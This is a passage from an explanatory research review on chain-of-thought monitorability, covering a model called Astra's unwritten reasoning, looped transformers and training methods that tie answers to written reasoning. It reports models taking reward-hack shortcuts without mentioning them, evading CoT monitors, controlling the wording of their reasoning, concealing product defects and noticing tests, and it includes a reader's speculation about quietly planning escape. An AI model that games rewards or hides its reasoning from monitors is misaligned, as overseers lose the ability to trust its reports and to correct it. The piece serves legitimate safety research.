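| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Lookups through several links | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
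| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Hash, a serial reasoning task | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points. However, the researchers sampled GPT-5.5 eight times per question but Astra only once, and they used a new system prompt to tell Astra not to plan, verify or reconsider. The prompt helped to get immediate answers from Astra, so it may account for part of the gain, but hardly for a rise from 1% to 55%.

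Sudoku and KenKen remain difficult. In KenKen, the player fills a grid so that no digit repeats in a row or column and the digits in each outlined group combine to a given number. Both puzzles tend to require many interdependent deductions, and the solver often has to undo a wrong guess. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, so length alone doesn't make a task hard for it. A lookup has one obvious next step, whereas a solver of these puzzles also has to find the cell where a deduction is possible.

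The overall horizon doesn't show this variation. Astra's horizon is about 24 minutes on competition mathematics alone (with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes), 1.5 minutes on sudoku, and 15 seconds on KenKen. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate, which covers only mathematics, is 30 minutes.

Readers of the September results disagreed about what a model could do with a horizon of this length. One said that a person needs only a few minutes to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to look for a route, and that a model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short for serious long-term planning or for evading good monitors, but called the trend extremely concerning. Both readers assume that a horizon measured mostly on puzzles and exam questions carries over to planning. The suite also includes open-ended questions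 about strategic scheming, on which Astra's score rose from 36% to 85%, but the model's answers to these are fairly long, so it can do part of its thinking as it writes them.

### Saturated benchmarks and invented tasks

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. A benchmark can't measure the limit of a model's ability if the model gets nearly everything right. The curve fitted to only the 31 short-answer benchmarks barely slopes and puts Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours. It implies that Astra would immediately solve 27% of tasks that take a person 96 hours, which is hard to believe.

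The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would get every question on them wrong. This lowered the estimated horizon from 2.5 hours to 18.7 minutes. They also tried other numbers and lengths of imaginary tasks. The table gives the median estimate for each case.

| Shortest imaginary tasks | 1 benchmark added | 3 added | 10 added | 20 added |
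|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1.1 hours | 39 min | 21 min | 16 min |
| 8 hours | 1.3 hours | 47 min | 28 min | 21 min |
| 32 hours | 1.6 hours | 60 min | 36 min | 28 min |

The estimate depends more on how many benchmarks the researchers invent than on how long the invented tasks are. They chose ten to balance the ten saturated ones, which they describe as a heuristic. One reader objected that nothing in the fitted curve predicts zeros. The researchers answered that a curve fitted to saturated tasks isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short tasks, such as KenKen. Assuming zero scores is safe for tasks that take days but more doubtful for two-hour tasks. If Astra could solve some of those, its horizon would be longer than estimated.

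Adding the imaginary benchmarks has much less effect on the length of task at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time. That length rises from 60 seconds to 1.5 minutes, because the real tasks already cover that part of the curve. About a minute is therefore the better-supported figure for what a model can do *reliably* without reasoning tokens.

Leaving out the saturated benchmarks instead gives a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which is probably too low because it ignores tasks that Astra has mastered. An appendix suggests comparing GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes with the median horizon of the 16 benchmarks that still give a usable horizon individually. It reports that median as two to three minutes, although the figures in its table give about four. By that comparison, Astra would hardly have improved on GPT-5.5, because the 16 benchmarks exclude many of the tasks on which it gained most.

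### Remembered answers

A high score without reasoning tokens could also come from memory. The benchmarks are public, so a model could have seen the questions and answers in its training data. This problem, known as contamination, matters more here than in ordinary testing because a remembered answer needs no written steps and would look the same as one the model worked out internally. The September tests don't rule it out, and GPQA Diamond is an obvious candidate because it had been in wide use for years.

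Contamination doesn't easily explain some of the results. Astra's score on competition mathematics, where contamination is also plausible, rose by 12 points with filler tokens before the answer. A model that remembered the answers would gain little from the extra positions. Astra also improved from 84% to 97% on GSM1K, a set of school problems written to check whether models had memorised an older set. Contamination may have inflated some scores, but it probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

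### Running the same layers more than once

Running a network's layers repeatedly lets it do more computation before it writes a token. In a looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, the output of a stack of layers is fed back into the same stack, and the model produces a token only after the last round. Every round uses the same weights, but the internal values change, so each round can build on the results of the one before.

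Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, describes several open models that work like this. Nanbeige4.2-3B has 22 layers and runs them twice, which makes 44 layer applications per token. A research model from 2025 loops only the middle of its stack. It has two layers at the start, four that it repeats $r$ times and two at the end, so the number of applications is

$$D = 2 + 4r + 2$$

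With 32 loops, that is 132.

| Model | Layers with their own weights | Layers repeated | Layer applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | all, twice | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | all, four times | 192 |
| Research model from 2025 | 8 | middle four, 32 times | 132 |

Looping saves memory for weights, but not computation. Running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. It also needs an equally large key-value cache, because each round produces its own values. When Nanbeige's developers made the two rounds share a cache, the model performed worse.

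By the argument about serial depth, doubling the number of layer applications in a single pass allows a chain of dependent operations about twice as long. In the problem of five objects and a series of swaps, a 22-layer network that applied one swap per layer could handle 22 swaps, or 44 if it ran its layers twice. If it instead combined neighbouring swaps in pairs, using two layers per round of pairing, running the layers twice could raise the limit from $2^{11}$ = 2,048 swaps to $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million.

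A fixed number of loops, however, still leaves the network within the complexity class TC⁰, because a stack of 22 layers that runs twice still has a fixed number of layers. The network can exceed that limit only if the number of loops can grow with the input. With suitable weights, a network that looped more often on longer lists could carry out enough rounds of pairing to solve the problem at any length. A few loops still add far less depth than a long run of reasoning tokens.

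Experiments suggest that looping improves a model's reasoning without increasing how much information it stores. In a study from June 2025 that Raschka summarises, reusing the layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorised information nearly unchanged. Similarly, the 2025 research model's score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, levelled off after about eight loops, while its performance on school mathematics and programming benefited from more.

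He, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Looping Beyond Twice* that, in large models, extra loops quickly bring less benefit and can even do harm, which is why earlier work typically settles on two. They find that the internal values become less stable with every loop. In networks that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, they also find that the same experts tend to be chosen each time, so extra loops add little that is new. A study from September 2026, also summarised by Raschka, compared looped and ordinary models of nearly equal size that used nearly the same amount of computation. It estimated that running the middle half of the layers twice reduced the training needed for a given level of performance by 7 to 18%.

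Small networks trained for one kind of task can loop far more often. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a 7-million-parameter model that solved 97.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme and was still improving after 20,000 effective steps. In earlier looped models, later rounds overwrote correct deductions and even undid finished solutions, a problem Liu calls latent overthinking. Liu's model learns how much of each update to accept. The result doesn't transfer directly to a general language model, but it shows that a network can do the long chains of deduction in sudoku, where Astra scored 31%, without writing any of them down. A model with that many loops would not need a scratchpad for such problems, so readers would have no written reasoning to inspect.

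### What OpenAI has confirmed about Astra

Two days before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth and linked this to hidden reasoning. OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is a looped transformer. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) also mentions reports that OpenAI may have deliberately limited how much of the model's reasoning is visible to make it more capable. OpenAI had not confirmed those reports by 5 September either. The article quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found it "extremely concerning" that Astra apparently solves hard competition problems "entirely in its head".

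OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor. The Stack quotes the model card, which describes monitorability as "significantly lower" than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's explanation that this means Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra still writes chains of thought, and OpenAI still monitors them.

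OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which is consistent with several designs. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, Astra could run up to 200 layers in sequence, either 200 different layers or 50 layers repeated four times. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from the statement that Astra has three or four loops. Raschka also thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that the statement would fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4 equally well.

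The argument that models need to think out loud depends more on a model's total depth than on how the model reaches it. Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's, whether or not it loops, so long computations still have to pass through the tokens. The concern in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* is mainly about later models. If developers can add more loops and performance keeps improving, this limit on depth could disappear. A design that gains little beyond a few loops would be much less worrying.

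### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

A model can also get better at answering immediately without any change in depth. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reported that no-CoT reasoning improves as the perplexity of the base model falls. The base model is the model as it stands after pretraining on large amounts of text, before any training to reason or to follow instructions. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text:

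$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ are the tokens of a text, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. If the model assigns four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is about 2.8, roughly as if it chose among three equally likely tokens each time. If it assigns them 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, the perplexity is about 1.6.

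A model that gets better at predicting text should also get better at reasoning without writing out steps, because people often write down a result without the working. For example, a worksheet may ask how many six-inch pieces a four-foot wire yields and print "8" right after the question. To give that 8 a high probability, the model has to convert feet to inches and divide within one forward pass. Pretraining rewards this unwritten work wherever a text skips steps. The easy gains from grammar and common phrases run out early, so later gains depend more on harder predictions like this one.

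draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and finds that the perplexity of base models correlates strongly with the no-CoT abilities of the models that developers make from them. The post calls on all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across released models can't separate perplexity from everything else that changes between one model and the next, such as later training. But if the link is causal, the problem is hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is what pretraining aims for.

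Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some changes in architecture improve no-CoT reasoning. They use no-CoT reasoning as one of two proxies for monitorability. The other is how well a model can control the wording of its reasoning, and they call both imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps might still write them out. They still conclude from the two proxies together that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

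### Whether scale or architecture made Astra harder to monitor

The Information's report suggested that looping was to blame. Pachocki rejected this. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring is "fragile" and getting weaker, but said the causes don't depend on changes in architecture. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay published a few days later, gives three reasons, including that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't verbalise any reasoning. As OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki knows the model's design, but he also has an interest in how people judge it.

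Raschka likewise attributes most of Astra's ability to better training methods and data. He suggests that the drop in monitorability may just reflect shorter reasoning chains, which capable models write because they make fewer mistakes. He notes that among earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

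The example is weaker than it looks. When OpenAI compared models of equal ability in 2025, the smaller ones that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, so Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna. The model card reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. If so, shorter chains can't be the whole explanation for Astra, and its chains must also contain less of the information a monitor needs at equal length.

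Astra's gains offer some support for the architectural explanation. Extra loops improve multi-step reasoning more than memory, and Astra improved greatly on causal reasoning and linked lookups but by only 10 points on crosswords, which rely heavily on knowledge. However, it gained just 6 points on sudoku, where more depth should also help, and 25 on science questions that require a lot of knowledge. Better pretraining could produce the same mix of gains.

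Pachocki's statement about depth suggests otherwise. If it also covers GPT-5.5, Astra can be at most four times as deep as GPT-5.5, and only if GPT-5.5 is at the bottom of the permitted range and Astra is at the top. Looping models gain less and less from extra rounds, so this difference alone seems too small to explain a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2. Astra probably uses its depth much better than GPT-5.5 does.

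The two explanations also overlap. Looped models predict text slightly better for the same amount of compute, so a developer who adds loops lowers perplexity and may improve silent reasoning for that reason alone. draganover argues that looping can raise no-CoT ability by more than the lower perplexity would. A developer could test this by training a looped and an ordinary model to the same perplexity and comparing how well they answer immediately. If the looped model did better, the architecture would have an effect beyond lowering perplexity. Equal results would suggest that looping is one more way to improve pretraining, and that avoiding it would do little to keep models readable.

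Neither result would fully explain the decline in monitorability, because the other two reasons in Pachocki's essay don't involve answering immediately. He writes that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning process and manipulating it. He also writes that it is becoming harder to keep training pressure away from the chain of thought, because reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages.

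## How training alters the link between reasoning and answer

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a chain of thought if a correct answer follows it, whether or not the chain describes how the model reached that answer. In its simplest form, each attempt changes the model's weights in proportion to

$$(r - b)\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid q, c)\right]$$

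Here $r$ is the reward for the attempt, $b$ is the average reward for that question, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to change the weights, $\theta$, to make the chain $c$ or the answer $a$ more likely. The update makes both more likely when $r$ is above $b$ and less likely when it is below. The formula does not compare the chain with the computation inside the model.

Suppose a correct answer to the wire question gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Without the professor's remark, the average reward is 0.695. The sound chain averages 0.95 and the faulty chain 0.10, so training reinforces the sound one. But it would reinforce an irrelevant chain just as strongly if the model then answered correctly 95% of the time straight from the question. The second term in the brackets can also strengthen the direct route. If the professor is usually right, the model gets more reward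 by following the remark, and no extra reward for mentioning that it did.

OpenAI is more hopeful, arguing that training in effect searches for the chains of thought that help most in reaching a high-reward answer. It adds that a model has no incentive to hide its thoughts if training doesn't penalize them. This is a good reason to expect useful content in the chain, but a useful chain can still omit something that influenced the answer.

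*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that outcome-based training can make reasoning easier to monitor, probably because the model settles on narrower and more predictable patterns. Higher monitorability was associated with more attention to the question, but often with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. The reasoning therefore became a better guide to the model's behaviour, without any sign that the answer relied on it more. Training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain in monitorability, and longer contexts could reduce the gain even when they improved performance.

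### When small models skip the written step

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied a case simple enough to show when a model uses its written step. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around at 97. For example, for the question 2 × 9 − 19, the written step is 18 − 19 and the answer is 96, because −1 wraps around to 96.

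A model can learn to calculate its answer from the written step (stepwise reasoning) or directly from the question (skip-step reasoning). Both give 96 here, so a reader can't tell from the transcript which one the model used. But if the 18 in the written step is changed to 50, a stepwise model answers 31, while a skip-step model still answers 96.

The researchers varied how reliable the question and the written step were. In some training examples they replaced a number in the question with a random one, and in some they replaced the first number in the written step. They always kept the answer to the original problem. The more often the step was wrong, the more a model could gain by ignoring it.

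With clean data, the models learned to reason step by step, although skipping the written step would have fitted the data equally well. They continued to use the step until the noise in it passed a threshold, then increasingly ignored it. This threshold was higher than the noise level in the question, so the models still used the step even when the question was slightly more reliable.

Wang, Alazali and Zhong attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since answering from the written step takes one operation and answering from the question takes two. When they lengthened the questions to three operations, the models relied more on the written step. This fits results for larger models, which tend to depend most on their chains when a problem is hard to solve without them.

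At moderate noise, the same model could go through both kinds of reasoning. It first learned the format, then reasoned stepwise, then mixed stepwise reasoning with skipping the step, and finally just skipped the step. During the mixed period, it temporarily became less certain of its answers. The researchers interpret this as a form of implicit self-checking, because the model has to resolve a conflict between the question and the step.

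These models learned by predicting the next token of reasoning chains that the researchers supplied, not by reinforcement learning. The experiments still show that a model can learn to use a written step faithfully without being rewarded for it, and that more training can undo this. A model that stops using the step keeps writing it, so a reader would see no change in the format.

### A penalty that changed the wording

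Developers can affect the written reasoning much more directly by penalising its content. Google did this by accident, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the case as an example of why the company doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, such as code that passes its tests by listing the expected outputs.

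Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

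If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, but mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So most of the 61% drop can't have come from shortcuts going unmentioned. The model must have used fewer such terms in chains that still mentioned a shortcut, or written less about shortcuts it didn't take.

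The wording changed more than the behaviour because the penalty applied to the wording, while the shortcut still earned its reward. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time and a shortcut 90%, and discussing the shortcut reduces the reward by 0.6. The average reward is then 0.4 for an honest attempt, 0.3 for a shortcut the model discusses, and 0.9 for a shortcut it doesn't mention.

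| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With these invented numbers, the penalty makes honesty score higher than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut scores highest. The real model already took some shortcuts silently, so training had examples to reinforce. The model also probably didn't need to mention a shortcut to take it, so it could leave out the mention and still take the shortcut.

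In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model's references to hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty probably caused the decline, although the comparison covers only two runs.

However, hiding the reasoning from the grader may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways training on outputs alone can change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because the output follows from the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, in which case the reward reinforces both. The paper's two proposed countermeasures gave better combinations of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

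### Controlling the wording of the reasoning

A model's reasoning is also harder to trust if the model can control how that reasoning is worded. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by instructing the model to write its chain of thought in a certain way, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a particular word. The score is the share of chains that comply.

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, with OpenAI, March 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its answers. The abstract of the conference version gives 5% for instructions such as discussing a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

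OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that leading models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% on a test of whether they can follow instructions about their reasoning, which has over 13,000 tasks. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. The score of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model dropped by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

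Forkast reports that the controllability of reasoning rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, nearly as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for its *answers*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol, but OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra may not be unique, since Cheng writes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models, which nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

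According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI also attributes this change to greater capability rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning. If that is right, the earlier decline during reinforcement learning was not a reliable guide to later models. In March, OpenAI had said it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

A low score may mean only that the model never learned to apply the instruction to its reasoning. Developers train models to follow instructions in their answers, but outcome-based training doesn't require them to do so in their reasoning. A low score therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning text is part of the computation, because a model with this training could fail to restyle the text even if it were a separate commentary. The decline in OLMo's score fits this explanation too, because training could have reinforced habits of wording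 that happened to accompany correct answers.

A model can score high and still use its written reasoning to reach the answer. In the wire problem, a model that avoids the word "inches" can still write "48" and use it in the next step. Lanham and colleagues found that rewording the start of a chain hardly affected accuracy, so a model can depend on the meaning of its reasoning while the exact words vary. A better test would check whether a model loses accuracy when it has to leave out the intermediate results.

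High controllability matters more for monitoring because it removes one reason to trust the text. A model that can choose its words could also leave out the ones a monitor looks for. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI's adversarial tests pushed it to do so. OpenAI also stresses that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall.

### Training the answer to depend on the chain

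Several groups have tried to strengthen the link through training. Jia and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and use four methods to alter how the model learns from it. The first stops the answer from attending to the question while the weight update is calculated. The second allows that attention but stops the model from learning through it. The third, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the update. The fourth perturbs the model's internal representation of the question so that the model learns not to depend on it too closely.

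The first test used a small Gemma model and arithmetic problems in which a Stanford professor's guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

However, a chain counts as mentioning the professor's guess whenever it contains the guessed number, even if it ends with that number as its own result. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the number in the question or in the chain and compared the effects on the answer. After ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the number in the question. After three of the four methods, it depended about equally on both numbers or more on the one in the chain. This is good evidence of a stronger influence that passes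 through the chain, but it doesn't show that the chain includes the number's source.

In a second test, models repaired faulty code and could earn the reward by writing code that looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests. Every training method led to such shortcuts, and the repaired code passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, the reasoning described a genuine analysis of the fault. With CoT Gradient, the reasoning much more often included the lookup code. That would help a monitor detect the shortcut, but the code in the reasoning is a draft of the answer and doesn't necessarily show why the model chose it.

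In the most relevant test, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model followed them no less often with CoT Gradient than with ordinary training, and its accuracy without hints was the same. But it explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary training went on, while the rate stayed stable with CoT Gradient. In this test, CoT Gradient helped preserve true statements about an influence on the answer, even though the model hadn't been trained with hints.

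*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses worked examples instead of rewards. It adds three altered versions of each example to the training data. For the wire question, they might look like this:

| Version | Question | Chain leads to | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The wire question | 8 | 8 |
| Counterfactual chain | The same question | 24 | 24 |
| Biased question | The question with a cue pointing to 24 | 8 | 8 |
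| Empty question | None | 8 | 8 |

The objective is to make the listed answer likely in all four cases. The model learns to write the chain only from the original version, so it doesn't learn to produce the faulty one. When the trained model answers a question, the software also blocks attention from the answer to the question.

The researchers tested three models on four benchmarks by cutting chains short, replacing them with dots, and swapping in counterfactual chains and questions. Overall faithfulness was on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest competing methods, and average accuracy remained competitive. These tests measure whether the answer follows the chain, which the training examples teach directly. The examples in the second row of the table also train the model to accept a false chain, so the method may weaken its ability to correct mistakes in its own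 reasoning.

Even when attention to the question is blocked, the answer can draw on information that the chain's text omits. The model wrote the chain while it could still attend to the question, so the internal values stored at the chain's positions can contain this information, just as the values stored at dots can. Wang, Yao and colleagues count this as part of the route through the chain. They found that deleting the question altogether, which leaves only the text, gave lower accuracy and faithfulness. This may be because the answer uses some of the unwritten information.

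### Rewarding chains that predict the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, change the reward itself. Their method samples 16 chains for each question and gives attempt $i$ a score based on how much its own chain helps to predict its answer:

$$\hat{I}_i = \log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, c_i) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} p_\theta(a_i \mid q, c_k)\right)$$

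The first term measures how likely the answer is after its own chain. The second measures how likely the same answer is, on average, after each of the 16 chains for that question. The score is positive if the answer's own chain makes it more likely than the chains do on average. Training adds the score, scaled and capped, to the task reward. The method doesn't need labels for which chains are honest.

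Suppose the wire question has only two chains instead of 16, and the model always answers 8 or 24. It answers 8 with probability 0.95 after the sound chain and 0.10 after the faulty one, an average of 0.525. If the model writes the sound chain and answers 8, the score is log(0.95/0.525) = 0.59. If it answers 24 instead, the score is log(0.05/0.475) = −2.25, which penalizes the mismatch. If the model always answered 8 after either chain, both chains would score zero, however accurately they described the calculation.

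The main tests gave Qwen models a chance to cheat. In one, any negative number counted as a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem. Even without a penalty on the reasoning, the models learned in two of three settings to write reasoning that looked genuine and then cheat. Adding a reward for reasoning that looked honest to a monitor made the monitor less accurate in all three. With the new score also in use, the monitor remained accurate in the mathematics and programming tests, and cheating either never took hold or died out. In the third setting, where models translated mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, cheating declined but didn't disappear.

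The method can also restore information that other training has removed. Anwar and colleagues first trained the larger gpt-oss model to reason more briefly on difficult science questions. They then continued training with the new score and a weak penalty on changes to its answers. Another language model judged coverage, meaning whether the chain contained the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer.

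| Version of gpt-oss | Accuracy | Coverage (out of 1) | Median reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.89 | 886 |
| After training for brevity | 46% | 0.74 | 256 |
| After further training with the new score | 46% | 0.86 | 598 |

The chains also became longer, which can raise coverage by itself. But a judge looking for the steps behind the answer found more of them, so the model had learned to do more than state its conclusion.

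### Truer text or better predictions

All these methods reward or enforce agreement between the chain and the answer, but a chain could achieve that by only stating the answer, without explaining it. Suppose a model works out the wire problem internally, writes only "The answer is 8," and then copies its answer from that chain. The chain is then sufficient, complete and necessary in Jia and colleagues' sense. Anwar and colleagues' score can also be high if the model's other chains give different answers.

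Wang, Yao and colleagues warn that forcing the chain alone to determine the answer could produce chains that simply reveal it, so they train the chain on ordinary examples. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their score could, in the limit, push the chain to replicate the output. They didn't see this happen, and they suggest this is because models naturally reason step by step and because the output usually isn't determined yet when the model writes the chain. The second reason is weaker for easy questions, where the output may be determined before the chain begins.

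In one example from their mathematics test, training with the score made the model's chain a reliable guide to its answer but did not make the reasoning any more correct. The problem was to find how much of a small snowball remains when half of a larger one has melted, and the correct answer is 1/5. The model trained without the score wrote a chain that ended in 1/2 and then cheated by answering −50. The model trained with the score wrote 1/2 and answered 1/2.

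Agreement between reasoning and answer can also improve because the answer changes instead of the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested a customer-support model that other researchers had trained to conceal product defects and to keep signs of this out of its reasoning. Before the new training, the model denied the defect in 75.7% of cases, and a monitor reading the reasoning judged its honesty correctly 72.8% of the time. Afterwards, the model disclosed the defect every time and the monitor was always right. Because the model had stopped concealing the defect, this result doesn't show that the method can make a deceptive model describe its deception.

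Anwar and colleagues came closer to testing this with Qwen3-32B, which sometimes identifies a prompt as an artificial test. The share of reasoning chains that included this observation rose from 11.8% to 28.1% under the strongest penalty on changes to the model's answers, and fell to 7.2% under the weakest. Both versions of the training also changed the model's behaviour, as it complied with far fewer harmful requests afterwards. They leave open whether the training brought out reasoning that was already there.

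Predicting the answer to one question is therefore too weak a requirement. Jia and colleagues mention a method by Hase and Potts that rewards chains for helping a second model predict what the first would do if the question changed. If the wire were five feet long, "The answer is 8" would be of little use, but a chain that converts feet to inches and divides by 6 would let the second model predict 10. A chain describing a method the first model didn't use could still pass this test if both methods gave 10. To catch it, researchers would have to choose changes for which the two methods give different answers.
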